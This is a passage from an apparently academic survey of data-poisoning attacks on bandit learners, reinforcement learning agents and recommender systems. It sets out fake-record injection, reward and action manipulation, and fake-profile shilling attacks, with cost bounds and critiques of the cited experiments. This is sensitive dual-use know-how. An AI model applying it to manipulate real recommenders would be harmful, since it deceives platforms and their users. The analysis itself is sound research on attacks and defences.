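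In a test on UCB with ten films and a million rounds, the attack's target was the least popular film, and UCB chose it 99.68% of the time. The remaining 0.32% is roughly the waiting period, since 346 plays of each of the other nine films account for 0.31%.

The attack's success depended heavily on timing. When Zeng and colleagues added the same fake records at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time. A thousand zeros can sharply lower the average of a few hundred honest ratings, but they hardly affect the average of several hundred thousand. The attacker therefore has to act early or add far more records.

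A site may also flag a sudden wave of bad reviews. Zeng and colleagues' second attack injects the records in batches of limited size, with pauses between them, and calculates how long each batch keeps the arm from being played. The proof assumes that the first batch alone pushes the arm's average below the target's, which small batches can't do. Ten zeros would lower the rival's average in the example from 0.80 to 0.78. The formula for the pause hides this problem because it squares the difference between the two averages, which removes its sign. In the experiment, batches of ten worked as well as a single injection, but the proof doesn't explain why.

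### Fake records and Thompson sampling

The attack on Thompson sampling has the same form but needs a wider margin to allow for lucky draws. The theorem's condition is also stricter. With ten arms and a million rounds, the target arm's mean reward must be more than 8 above the lowest reward, even if the rewards have no noise.

In the experiment, Thompson sampling chose the target 99.99% of the time after an average of 17.65 fake records, or about two for each of the nine rivals. The arms had mean rewards between 0.45 and 0.9, and each rival had about 14 genuine plays before the injection. To keep such an arm out of play for a million rounds, two fake records would have to average about −12, so they can't have been ordinary ratings. The simulation therefore shows that the attack works when the range of valid rewards is very wide, but doesn't show that two ordinary bad ratings per rival would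 be enough.

In Zeng and colleagues' general attack, the attacker adds records in proportion to n + B instead of n, to allow for up to B further plays of each trailing arm. The attacker doesn't need to know the learner's rule but does need a value for B. For epsilon-greedy, B comes from the exploration schedule. For UCB, it is about 9σ² log T/g², where g is how far the arm trails.

### Rewriting a day's data

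Attacks on stored data began with a more limited aim. Liu and Shroff gave their attacker access to a finished batch of T rounds before the learner updated. The attacker wants the learner to choose the target in the next round, with probability at least 1 − δ, and looks for the smallest set of changes, measured by the sum of their squares. What the changes must achieve depends on the learner:

- For epsilon-greedy, the target's average must exceed every other arm's by a small margin.
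- For UCB, the target's average plus its bonus must exceed every other arm's total.
- For Thompson sampling, the chances that each other arm gets a higher draw than the target must add up to at most δ.

All three are convex optimisation problems, which standard software solves quickly. Liu and Shroff ran 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 rounds each. The target arm had a mean reward of 0, and the other arms' means were random numbers between 0 and 1. Every attack succeeded. They measured effort as the size of the changes divided by the size of the original rewards, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. The ratio was below 10% for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

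UCB's figure is probably low because each play reduces the leading arm's bonus, which leaves the arms' totals nearly level after many rounds. A small change is then enough to decide which arm UCB plays next. Controlling a long run of choices is much harder, because honest rewards start to correct the learner as soon as it resumes.

An attacker who knew only that the site ran one of these three learners could impose all three conditions at once, and the problem would still be convex. The changes would be at least as large as those needed to attack the most resistant learner on that data.

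### Fake records before launch

Many sites give a bandit learner past data before launch. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues study an attacker who can add fake records to this data but has no access afterwards. The attacker knows the learner's algorithm, the horizon and the range of valid rewards, and sees the few genuine records already there. The attack cost is the number of fake records. Against UCB, the attacker aims to make the learner choose the target arm in every round after launch.

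Their main result concerns targets whose mean reward is at or very near the lowest possible value, such as an article that almost nobody clicks on. Suppose the attacker adds n records with the highest reward to the target, and M records with the lowest reward to the K − 1 other arms combined. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest rewards.

By the last round, about T genuine rewards near the floor have diluted the n fake ones, so the target's average is only about Rn/T above the floor. No other arm's average can be below the floor. UCB therefore chooses the target only if every other arm's bonus is below Rn/T. Since an arm with N records has a bonus of 3σ√(log T / N), each rival needs at least 9σ² log T/(Rn/T)² records. Adding these up gives

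n² × M ≥ 9σ²(K − 1) T² log T / R².

For a given value of n²M, the total n + M is smallest when n is twice M. The lowest possible cost is then

Λ = 3 × ( 9σ²(K − 1) T² log T / (4R²) )^(1/3),

which is of order T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3). The attack that Zeng and colleagues construct has this cost, apart from terms that become negligible as T grows.

The same inequality gives the cost of dividing the fake records differently:

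| Share spent on the target | Cost, as a multiple of Λ |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.22 |
| 67% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.06 |
| 10% | 2.54 |
| 1% | 11.4 |

An attacker can vary the share of the cost that goes to the target, but the cost grows without limit as that share approaches zero. Any attack whose cost stays within a constant factor of Λ must therefore keep the share from approaching zero. Zeng and colleagues prove that this still holds if the attacker accepts up to order Λ plays of other arms, provided the number of fake records is also certain to be of order Λ. For the cost to match Λ exactly in the long run, the target's share must approach two thirds.

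### Why promotion pays here

The usual strategy of lowering the other arms' rewards and leaving the target's alone works only if the attacker can push those arms well below the target. If the target's mean reward is already zero, the lowest possible value, UCB will keep returning to the other arms no matter how many zero rewards they give. The attacker then has to raise the target's rewards slightly. The necessary increase shrinks as the number of rounds T grows, so the attack cost stays sublinear in T.

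With ten arms, clicks as rewards and a million rounds, Λ is about 124,000 records, of which 82,000 are clicks on the target and about 4,600 are non-clicks on each rival. The attack therefore needs one fake record for every eight rounds. Over 100 million rounds, it needs about one for every 34 rounds.

The usual advice holds again if the target's mean is clearly above the floor. If the target's click rate is known to be 0.3, one record for the target and about 345 for each rival are enough, or some 3,100 in total. The advice stops holding when the target's mean falls below about (K log T/T)^(1/3). This threshold is 0.05 in the example, and many real click rates are lower.

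The attacker also has to be sure of the target's mean. With five genuine records per arm, as in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the confidence width is so large that the attacker has to assume the target's click rate is at the floor, whatever it actually is. A target with a click rate of 0.3 would then require about 124,000 records instead of 3,100, only because the attacker doesn't know the environment.

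The experiments targeted a film from the MovieLens ratings that only 11 of 669 people had rated highly. Under the attack, UCB chose this film in every round after launch, in every repeat. For comparison, another attacker had full access during the run and set every non-target reward to 0. This attacker failed, because after a million rounds with ten arms, UCB was still choosing other films in nearly half of all rounds.

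In its second phase, the observation-free attack of Xu and colleagues also raises the target's rewards, but only enough to bring the target's average back to about its true mean. The attack's cost is still of order K log T/μ², and the attack has no valid settings when μ is 0.

### The same attack on other learners

Zeng and colleagues extend the attack to Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and the wider class of learners with a limit on further plays. They prove a matching lower bound only for UCB. For a target at the floor, the costs are as follows, with the numbers worked out for ten arms, clicks, a million rounds and δ = 0.05:

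| Learner | Order of the cost | Fake records | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3) | 124,000 | two thirds |
| Thompson sampling | T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3) | 161,000 | two thirds |
| Epsilon-greedy, exploring with probability K/t | √(TK log T) | 31,000 | half |
| Wider class | √(TA) | depends on A | half |

In the last row, A is the number of genuine starting records for the other arms plus the number of further plays the attacker has to allow for. The figure for epsilon-greedy assumes there are no genuine starting records. Under the attack, epsilon-greedy chooses the target whenever it isn't exploring, but the attack doesn't prevent its random plays, so it doesn't choose the target in every round.

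Thompson sampling behaves like UCB because the spread of its draws shrinks at the same rate as UCB's bonus. Epsilon-greedy has no bonus for the attacker to overcome. Each rival gets at most B random plays. Even if every one of those plays earns the top reward, about RB/b fake zeros keep the rival's average within b of the floor. Halving b doubles the number of fake zeros needed, but quadruples it for UCB, so the best way to divide the records differs.

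When rewards have a floor and the target is close to it, the attack on epsilon-greedy requires less tampering than any possible attack on UCB once T is large enough. This reverses the ranking for attacks with unlimited rewards, where epsilon-greedy required more tampering in the long run because of its forced exploration. UCB is harder to attack here because its bonus makes it keep returning to arms whose estimated rewards are only slightly below the best.

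The general attack in the last row suits UCB poorly. It allows for the further plays that UCB would make given only the genuine starting data, and does not account for fake records also shrinking UCB's bonus. If the attacker keeps the rivals' averages at half the target's height above the floor, this allowance leads to a cost of order T^(3/4) × (K log T)^(1/4). With ten arms and a million rounds, that is about twice the tailored attack's cost, ignoring constants, and the ratio grows only as T^(1/12).

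## Reinforcement learning: not knowing the world and not knowing the learner

In a bandit problem, the learner's choice affects only its immediate reward. In reinforcement learning, it also influences the situation the learner faces next, called the state. A sensational story may win a click now but leave the reader less willing to click on the next one. The environment therefore consists of a mean reward for each action in each state and the probabilities of the states that could follow. Instead of a target arm, the attacker has a target policy, which specifies an action for each state. Learners usually act in episodes of H steps, such as one reader's visit to a site. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step.

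The "black-box" attackers in this section know neither the environment nor the learner's algorithm. As in the oracle attack, they can rely on the learner's regret guarantee instead of knowing its algorithm. But they still have to learn where each action leads, or use an attack that doesn't require knowing this.

### Why states matter to the attacker

In their 2022 paper on reinforcement learning, Rangi and colleagues use an example with two states, two actions and two steps. The learner can stay in its current state or switch to the other one, and the mean rewards are as follows:

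| State | Staying | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The target policy is always to stay. From state 1, this policy earns 0.5 over two steps, while switching first and then staying in state 2 earns 1.6. The attacker must therefore subtract more than 1.1 from the first reward for switching, although that reward is only 0.75 higher than the one for staying. The other 0.35 is the gain from spending the second step in state 2 instead of state 1, which an attacker can't calculate without knowing where switching leads.

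The white-box attack that Rakhsha and colleagues use as a benchmark makes this calculation in general. It leaves the rewards of target actions alone, and for any other action a in state s

amount subtracted = max(Q(s, a) − V(s) + ε/μ, 0).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward from taking a once in s and then following the target policy, and V(s) is the expected future reward from following the target policy throughout. The margin ε is divided by μ, the share of time that a learner deviating in this way spends in s, because a mistake in a rarely visited state reduces the learner's overall reward only slightly.

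### Using the first victims to explore

U2, a black-box attack by Rakhsha and colleagues, requires no advance knowledge of the environment or the learner. It targets L learners that take turns in the same environment for T steps each, such as virtual assistants that adapt to similar users. The attacker uses the first few learners to collect data about the environment and then attacks the rest.

During exploration, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen by coin flip. All policies are then equally good, and a competent learner has to try every action to check that none is better. If it neglected one, it would do badly in an almost identical environment where that action was slightly better. For example, suppose every policy that uses a certain action in some state spends at least 10% of its time in that state, and the learner finds a policy within 0.001 of the best with probability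 0.9999. By Lemma 5.1, the learner then takes that action at least about 520 times, with probability 0.9. Halving the 0.001 error would quadruple the guaranteed number, so a better learner again makes the attacker's job easier.

After each learner, the attacker works out which environments are consistent with the data and calculates subtractions large enough for all of them. The attack begins once these exceed the white-box subtractions by at most m, a tolerance the attacker chooses. Halving m roughly quadruples the bound on the number of learners needed for exploration.

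Rakhsha and colleagues measure the average cost per step and add a penalty λ for each step on which a learner departs from the target policy. If each learner departs at most N times and Δ is the largest white-box subtraction, the bounds are

white-box: (Δ + λ) × N/T

U2: (Δ + λ + m) × N/T + c × k/L,

where k is the number of learners used for exploration, which grows as log L, and c is the cost of a coin-flip step. Both terms for U2 shrink as T and L grow, so its average cost approaches zero, like that of the white-box attack.

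The total cost of exploration is still linear in T, because the attacker gives at least one learner coin-flip rewards for its entire run, so if there is only one victim, the attack never begins. Switching to the attack mid-run would avoid this, but the learner's rewards would then change over time, which is also what undermines the proof for ACE. Under U2, each learner faces the same reward distributions throughout its run, so its guarantee applies.

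The learners must rarely choose clearly inferior actions and must find a nearly optimal policy within T steps with high probability. Sublinear regret is enough for both, and the attacker doesn't need to know its growth rate. Every policy must also sometimes reach every state in the environment. An attacker who has already watched many other learners in the same environment can skip the exploration.

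### Assuming the worst about where actions lead

Rangi and colleagues remove the linear term by not estimating the transition probabilities at all. Their attacker estimates only the mean rewards and assumes that a non-target action leads to the best possible future and the target action to the worst. If the learner chooses a non-target action on step h, the attacker replaces its reward with

low(target action) − ε − (H − h) × (highest high estimate − lowest low estimate).

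The low estimate is an action's average reward minus a confidence width, and the high estimate is the average plus that width. The last bracket covers all states and actions. In the example, if the estimates are exact, the attacker reports a reward of 0.25 − ε − 0.75 = −0.5 − ε for switching on the first step. This subtracts 1.5 + ε from the reward, while an attacker who knows that switching leads to state 2 subtracts 1.1 + ε.

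If a learner's regret over T episodes is of order √T, so is the attack cost, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total for attacking L learners one after another is then L√T, while Rangi and colleagues put U2's attack cost at T log L + L√T. Ignoring constants, when T is one million, these totals are 1 million and 7.9 million for 1,000 learners, and 100 million and about 112 million for 100,000 learners. Avoiding exploration therefore matters mainly when there are few victims.

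The paper describes the effect of not knowing the environment as an additional cost of order √(log T). This amount is added to every altered reward, so it multiplies the total. At realistic sizes, constants matter at least as much. With ten steps, ten states, five actions, a million episodes, noise of σ = 0.1 and mean rewards between −1 and 1, the formulas in the proofs limit each change to about 83 for the black-box attacker and 11 for one who knows the environment, leaving out ε. The term containing √(log T) accounts for 39 of the 83.

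The theorem assumes only that the learner has regret of order √T when nobody interferes. But the false rewards drift as the attacker's estimates improve, so the proof has the same gap as the one for ACE, although here the margin ε doesn't shrink.

### Rewards between 0 and 1

If rewards can't go below 0, the attacker can lower the reward for switching only to 0. Switching and then staying in state 2 still earns 0.6, more than the target policy's 0.5. Rangi and colleagues conclude that changing rewards alone can't always succeed, even for an attacker who knows the environment.

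In their proof, the attacker can change a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy, and staying in state 2 is part of that policy. If every episode starts in state 1, a learner that follows the target policy never reaches state 2. The attacker could then cut the reward for staying in state 2 to 0.2 at little cost, which would make the target policy the best choice in both states. The impossibility result therefore also depends on episodes regularly starting in state 2.

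An attacker who can change actions as well as rewards doesn't need to estimate anything. Whenever the learner picks a non-target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. The learner moves between states as if it had followed the target policy, but gets no reward for that step. In the example, a learner that tries to switch and then stays earns 0.25 instead of 0.5.

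The learner now faces a fixed environment, so its regret guarantee applies. The attack requires corruption of order √T divided by the smallest mean reward of any target action. Rangi and colleagues also give a version for an attacker who knows the environment, but its bound on corruption is no lower. They identify a learner with regret of order √T that withstands smaller amounts of corruption, so no attack can succeed with a lower order of corruption against every such learner.

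### Changing only the actions

In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai extend their action attack on bandits to environments with states. The attack cost is the number of actions the attacker changes.

They start with an attacker who knows the environment. This attacker could swap the best action and the target action whenever the learner picks either, which makes the target policy look best, but the cost would be linear, as it is for raising a target arm's rewards. Their α-portion attack leaves target actions alone. When the learner picks anything else, the attacker substitutes the worst action with probability α and the target action otherwise. "Worst" means worst if the learner follows the target policy afterwards. The expected cost is at most

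R(T)/(αD),

where T is now the total number of steps and D is the target action's smallest lead over the worst action in any state at any step. The best choice is α = 1. The target action must not be the worst anywhere, which excludes the two-state example.

The black-box version, LCB-H, has to find the worst actions by estimating how well the target policy does after each action. The attacker therefore needs episodes that follow the target policy to the end, and sets α to 1/H to get them. With ten steps, even if the learner departs from the target policy on all nine later steps, the attacker keeps the episode on target with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. When the attacker does substitute a bad action, it chooses the one with the lowest estimate minus a confidence width. With S states, A actions and failure probability of order p, the cost is at most

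H × R(T)/D + 307 × SAH⁴ log(2SAT/p)/D²,

leaving out a term that grows more slowly than R(T). The factor H arises because the attacker makes only one departure in H look bad, and the second term is the cost of finding the worst actions.

Here R(T) is the learner's dynamic regret, a stricter measure that compares the learner with the best policy for each separate episode. Ordinary regret is not enough because the attacker's substitutions change as the attacker learns. The black-box theorem therefore covers fewer learners than the white-box one. For UCB-H, a UCB-type learner designed for fixed environments, Liu and Lai prove separately that the attack cost is of order log T.

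In the experiment, LCB-H attacked three UCB-type learners for a billion episodes, with ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode. Its attack cost grew logarithmically and nearly matched that of the white-box attack. But the white-box attacker also used α = 1/H. With α = 1, its cost bound would be ten times lower, so the experiment understates the value of knowing the environment. The black-box bound is also far too loose to predict these results. Even with D = 0.5 and p = 0.05, its second term is about 19 billion, nearly twice the experiment's 10 billion steps.

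### A test for linear environments

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study environments in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of features (linear Markov decision processes). As in linear bandits, changing one action's reward can affect others, so an attacker cannot promote some targets with only a little tampering.

Their test solves a convex optimisation problem to find the false reward weights, limited in size, that maximise ε* while leaving the target policy's own rewards unchanged. Here ε* is the target action's smallest lead in future reward over any other action, across the states that the target policy visits. If ε* is positive, an attacker who knows the environment can use these weights to steer any no-regret learner to the target policy at a sublinear cost. Otherwise, at least one no-regret learner, a version of LSVI-UCB, resists every such attack, though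 others may not.

For the two-state example, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report an ε* of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. This value holds only if rewards cannot fall below 0 and some episodes start in state 2. The test's own limit on reward size would allow a reward of −1 for switching, which puts the target at least 0.9 ahead. So whether a target is attackable depends on how low rewards can go as well as on the features.

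To test the predictions, they trained neural networks to find linear features for four standard tasks. Because training is partly random, the same task sometimes came out as attackable and sometimes as robust. For each task, they collected 100 versions of each kind and ran the white-box attack for 20,000 episodes. Judged by the learner's final behaviour, the predictions were right in these shares of cases:

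| Task | Predicted attackable | Predicted robust |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (a running robot) | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% |

Each task appears in both columns, so the test classifies a learned description of the task rather than the task itself. The attacker's description also has to be accurate. In a separate experiment on artificial environments, small errors in the features often reversed the sign of ε*, while errors in the transition probabilities never did. Errors in the reward weights mattered mainly when ε* was close to zero.

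The black-box attacker first gives false rewards that make the target policy look best, then uses the resulting data to calculate how much to lower the other actions' rewards. If the first stage lasts about √T episodes, the attack cost is of order T^(3/4), the same as against LinUCB in linear bandits. For an attacker who knows the environment, the cost is of order √T against a learner with regret of order √T. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, the black-box attack cost is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for the attacker who knows the environment.

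The black-box theorem covers only learners like UCRL, which act on the most optimistic model of the environment that fits their data. It assumes, without proof, a limit on how much the false rewards from the opening stage disturb such a learner later. It also assumes that the attacker knows the features, which the attacker in the experiments had to estimate. The opening stage in the experiments lasted for 5,000 of the 20,000 episodes, although √T would be only 141. The paper shows the results as curves without success rates. The growth in attack cost slowed over time in attackable versions but not in robust ones.

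### The price of each kind of ignorance

The table compares the orders of the cost bounds for learners with regret of order √T, leaving out most constants:

| Attack | Environment known | Environment unknown | Learners covered if the environment is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues, L learners | L√T | T log L + L√T | No-regret |
| Rangi and colleagues, rewards only | √T | √T × √(log T) | Regret of order √T, if drift does no harm |
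| Rangi and colleagues, rewards and actions | √T | √T | Regret of order √T |
| Liu and Lai, actions only | √T | H√T + log T | Dynamic regret of order √T |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, linear | √T | T^(3/4) | Similar to UCRL |

None of these attacks uses the learner's algorithm, even when the environment is known, so the whole difference between the two cost columns comes from not knowing the environment. Better attacks might reduce that difference, since these costs are upper bounds. Measuring how much not knowing the learner adds to the cost would require comparing these attacks with one written for a particular algorithm. The nearest evidence concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future rewards. According to Rakhsha and colleagues, an attacker who reads this table can enforce the target policy exponentially faster than one whose changes don't depend on it. That result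 is about time, not total cost, and the attacker needs access to the learner's memory as well as knowledge of its algorithm.

Knowledge of the learner can also matter more when the attacker doesn't know the environment. An attacker who is still estimating the environment usually has to know that the victim can cope with drifting feedback. U2 avoids this requirement by using up whole learners for exploration, and the attack on both rewards and actions avoids it because it requires no estimation.

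## Fake profiles in recommender systems

The learners in earlier sections update after each choice and reward. Many recommenders instead train on a stored table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each filled entry is a star rating or a mark showing that the user clicked on the item or bought it. Most entries are empty, and the recommender predicts them from patterns in the filled ones, a method called collaborative filtering. Anyone who can open an account can add a row to the table.

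### From the table to a recommendation

Neighbourhood methods work directly on the table of ratings. A user-based method finds people whose ratings resemble yours and recommends what they liked. An item-based method treats items as similar if the same people tend to like them, and recommends those most similar to your favourites.

Matrix factorisation gives each user and each item a short vector of numbers and predicts a score with the same kind of weighted sum as a linear contextual bandit. Training adjusts both sets of vectors until the scores fit the filled entries. WRMF is a standard example. Graph models such as LightGCN and NGCF also mix each user's vector with those of the items the user liked, and each item's vector with those of the users who liked it. In all these models, a new row can change other people's recommendations because an item's vector depends on everyone who rated it.

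### Cost, success and missing guarantees

Researchers measure the resources these attacks need in fake users, usually as a percentage of the real ones, and limit how many items each fake user may rate. Rating more items doesn't always strengthen an attack. In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, the attack on a film dataset grew weaker as the fake users rated more films. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) offers a likely reason, which is that a long profile may also promote the target's competitors.

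The usual measure of success is the hit rate, the share of real users whose top 10, 20 or 50 recommendations include the target (or one of several targets). This is much less demanding than the standard for bandits, where the learner had to choose the target in nearly every round. Many of the attacks below have hit rates of only a few percent.

There are almost no guarantees for fake-profile attacks like those for attacks on bandits. The oracle attack works on every no-regret learner because the attacker controls all the evidence about the arms it wants to suppress. A recommender keeps its genuine ratings, as bandit learners do when an attacker only adds fake records, and it need not give new profiles any weight. For example, a site that trained only on accounts more than a year old might recommend well, and new fake accounts would have no effect on it. Knowing only that a recommender works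 well therefore can't guarantee that an attack on it will succeed.

The nearest thing to an exception is a bound that Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, prove for an attacker who optimises fake profiles on a substitute, meaning the attacker's own model trained on a copy of the data. Their attack loss is low when the target ranks high for real users. If the victim's parameters lie within a distance ε of the substitute's, then

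loss on the victim ≤ loss on the substitute + ε × slope + ½Lε²,

where the slope is that of the attack loss at the substitute's parameters and L limits how fast the slope can change. The attacker can't check the condition without seeing the victim's parameters. Distance is also a poor measure of how alike two models are. Reversing the sign of every number in a factorisation model leaves all its scores unchanged, but moves the parameters by twice their own length. Two victims with identical recommendations can therefore fall on opposite sides of the condition.

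### Four levels of knowledge

Attacks on these recommenders need different amounts of information:

- Random profiles rate the target highly and fill the rest with randomly sampled items. They need no knowledge of the model.
- Average profiles copy each item's average rating, and popular-item profiles (the "bandwagon" attack) include items that many people like. Both need knowledge of the data but not of the model.
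- Substitute-model attacks need a copy of the rating table or part of it. The attacker adjusts the fake rows until the target does well on the substitute, and hopes the victim reacts in the same way.
- White-box attacks optimise the fake rows on the victim itself.

The names for these levels vary. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a software library for comparing attacks and defences, uses "grey-box" for an attacker who has part of the training data but doesn't know the model, and "black-box" for one who can only see what the site recommends to a few accounts. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) classes GSPAttack, which uses a substitute graph model, as grey-box, but *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists it as black-box.

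### The early attacks

The first attacks used rules of thumb. Lam and Riedl proposed fake profiles that gave high ratings to the target item and average ratings to random other items, and Burke and colleagues replaced the random items with popular ones (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020, *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*). *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) describes this early work as mostly agnostic to the recommender and its results as unsatisfactory. Researchers then designed attacks for particular types of recommender, including graph-based and factorisation models.

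*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that random filling worked better against user-based neighbourhood methods than against item-based ones. This may be because of how the two methods measure similarity. A simple user-based method compares two people by the correlation between their ratings on the items both have rated. If they share only two items, and each person gave those items different ratings, the correlation is exactly 1 or −1. A randomly filled profile shares a few items with many real users, so by chance it correlates strongly with some of them, and its rating of the target item then affects their recommendations.

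To recommend the target, an item-based method needs many people who like both it and some other item. Suppose 60 fake users each add the target and 37 random films from a catalogue of 3,231 others. On average, only 60 × 37 / 3,231 = 0.7 fake users link the target to each film, too few to matter for a film with dozens of genuine fans.

Tailoring an attack to the victim's algorithm helped even against neighbourhood methods. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports that, with 1% fake users on the FilmTrust ratings, an attack designed for these methods had ten times the hit rate of random, average and popular-item profiles.

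Tang and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the early experiments with optimised attacks. The substitute and the victim were the same model, so the results were upper limits and gave little indication of how well the attacks would work on an unknown victim. The attackers also calculated the effect of a change in the fake data as if the trained model's parameters didn't depend on that data. A white-box attack could therefore be much less effective than the attacker's knowledge allowed.

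### Random and optimised profiles on the same victims

Xie and colleagues compared the simple attacks with several optimised ones on five recommenders. For MovieLens-1M they added 60 fake users to 6,014 real ones and promoted five randomly chosen films. The optimised attacks all used WRMF as the substitute. The hit rates for the top 20, averaged over ten runs, include those of an attack by Tang and colleagues:

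| Attack | WRMF | BPR | LightGCN | SGL | SimGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14% | 2.94% | 4.17% | 1.71% | 1.52% |
| Random | 6.20% | 2.96% | 4.16% | 1.75% | 1.59% |
| Popular items | 6.30% | 2.98% | 4.18% | 1.79% | 1.67% |
| Tang and colleagues, on WRMF substitute | 7.43% | 3.33% | 4.91% | 1.96% | 2.03% |

Random filling had essentially no effect on the first four recommenders, where the results differed from no attack by far less than the variation between runs. On SimGCL it gained 0.07 percentage points, or only about four users, which is slightly more than that variation. The optimised attack gained 1.29 percentage points on WRMF, or about 78 real users for 60 fake ones, and 0.39 points on BPR, or about 23 users.

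The gains nearly disappear on a large catalogue. Amazon-book has 52,643 users and 91,599 books, so adding 1% fake users means adding 526. Against WRMF, the optimised attack raised the hit rate from 0.162% to 0.182%, or about 11 more users, while filling the fake profiles at random added about one.

Yang and colleagues used more fake users, equal to 3% of the real ones, on much smaller datasets, and random filling had far higher hit rates. On the Amazon Musical Instruments data, with 43 fake users and 900 products, its top-10 hit rate was 26% on WRMF, 15% on NCF (a neural-network recommender) and 6% on LightGCN. Random filling was still the weakest attack or close to it on every dataset. The results table doesn't include hit rates without an attack, so these rates may include hits the target product would have had anyway.

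One of their other attacks, PGA, was written for factorisation models. Yang and colleagues say that it fails to transfer to NCF and LightGCN. Its hit rate divided by that of random filling tells a different story:

| Dataset | WRMF | NCF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical Instruments | 1.47 | 1.09 | 1.48 |
| Automotive | 1.37 | 1.14 | 1.73 |
| Yelp | 1.15 | 1.08 | 1.81 |

PGA lost most of its lead on NCF. On LightGCN, however, its relative lead was at least as large as on WRMF, the factorisation model it was designed for, although all the hit rates were lower. An attack designed for deep-learning recommenders also beat PGA on WRMF in all three datasets, for example by 44% to 39% on Musical Instruments. So a better attack can beat an older one even on a type of model that only the older one was designed for.

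### How much a matching substitute is worth

The cleanest test of how much knowing the algorithm helps changes only the substitute and keeps the attack, data and budget fixed. Xie and colleagues repeated their MovieLens-1M comparison with LightGCN as the substitute, which allows this test for two victims. The table gives the average gain in hit rate over no attack, in percentage points, for five optimised attacks. The last two rows are for the same attacks with SharpAP, an addition by Xie and colleagues, which searches for fake profiles that would still work if the substitute's parameters shifted slightly in the least favourable direction.

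| Attacks | Victim | Substitute of the same type | Substitute of the other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | WRMF | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| Original | LightGCN | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| With SharpAP | WRMF | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| With SharpAP | LightGCN | 1.87 | 2.19 |

With the original attacks, the wrong substitute kept about four fifths of the gain in hits, and individual attacks kept between 64% and 96%. Knowing which of the two models the site runs therefore increased the gain in hits by about a quarter, far less than the difference between an optimised attack and random filling.

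With SharpAP, the advantage of knowing the victim's algorithm reversed on LightGCN. All five attacks did better against it when optimised on WRMF than on LightGCN itself. Xie and colleagues suggest that fake data generated using LightGCN overfits to quirks of its graph calculations. If so, an attacker may do better with a simple substitute than with an exact copy of the victim's algorithm.

These small differences call for some caution. The two tables give different rates for the unattacked SimGCL, 1.52% and 2.42%, although the choice of substitute can't affect an unattacked model. For one attack with SharpAP, they also give identical hit rates on WRMF and BPR under both substitutes, which would be an odd coincidence.

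Yang and colleagues found a larger benefit from using a substitute model that matches the victim. They tested two attacks that add written reviews to the ratings on two recommenders, DeepCoNN and DeepCoNN++. Their own attack used DeepCoNN++ as its substitute. With 3% fake users, its hit rate for Musical Instruments was 56% on DeepCoNN and 74% on DeepCoNN++. For Yelp, the rates were 26% and 45%. But DeepCoNN++ might simply be easier to attack than DeepCoNN.

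### When simple profiles keep up

In experiments by Qiao and colleagues, simple attacks often matched an optimised one. They added 1% fake users to three datasets to promote five unpopular items on five recommenders. Popular-item profiles had a top-50 hit rate at least as high as that of CLeaR, an optimised attack that Qiao and colleagues describe as white-box, in 9 of the 15 combinations of dataset and recommender. In 11 combinations, at least one of random and popular-item profiles did so. Popular-item profiles also beat GSPAttack, which uses a substitute model, in 7 combinations.

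The results for Douban, a Chinese review site, show how irregular the order is. There were 28 fake users and 2,848 real ones.

| Victim | None | Random | Popular items | GSPAttack | CLeaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGCF | 0.02% | 0.33% | 0.23% | 0.40% | 0.28% |
| LightGCN | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.22% | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| SimGCL | 0.01% | 1.08% | 1.10% | 0.60% | 0.48% |
| EGCF | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.52% | 0.59% | 0.25% |
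| LightCCF | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.46% | 0.73% | 0.13% |

CLeaR was designed to attack recommenders that use contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar results for slightly altered versions of the same data. SimGCL is one such recommender, but random profiles beat CLeaR on it in all three datasets.

Many of these differences amount to only a few users. On NGCF, random filling reached about nine users and CLeaR about eight. Qiao and colleagues also report a second score, NDCG, which gives less credit for a hit further down the list. Under their definition of a hit, NDCG can't exceed the hit rate, but on MovieLens-1M it does for nearly every attack, so the figures are inconsistent. The table is reasonable evidence that the white-box attack had no consistent lead, but not that random filling is better.

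Nguyen and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, found a clear ranking instead. They gave every attack the same number of fake users, again promoted unpopular items, and measured top-10 hit rates. On the Douban Movie data, GSPAttack's hit rate was about 2.5 times that of random filling and CLeaR's about 2.9 times, on both NGCF and LightGCN. In the earlier experiments, the ratios were similar for LightGCN (2.8 and 2.9) but only 1.2 and 0.8 for NGCF.

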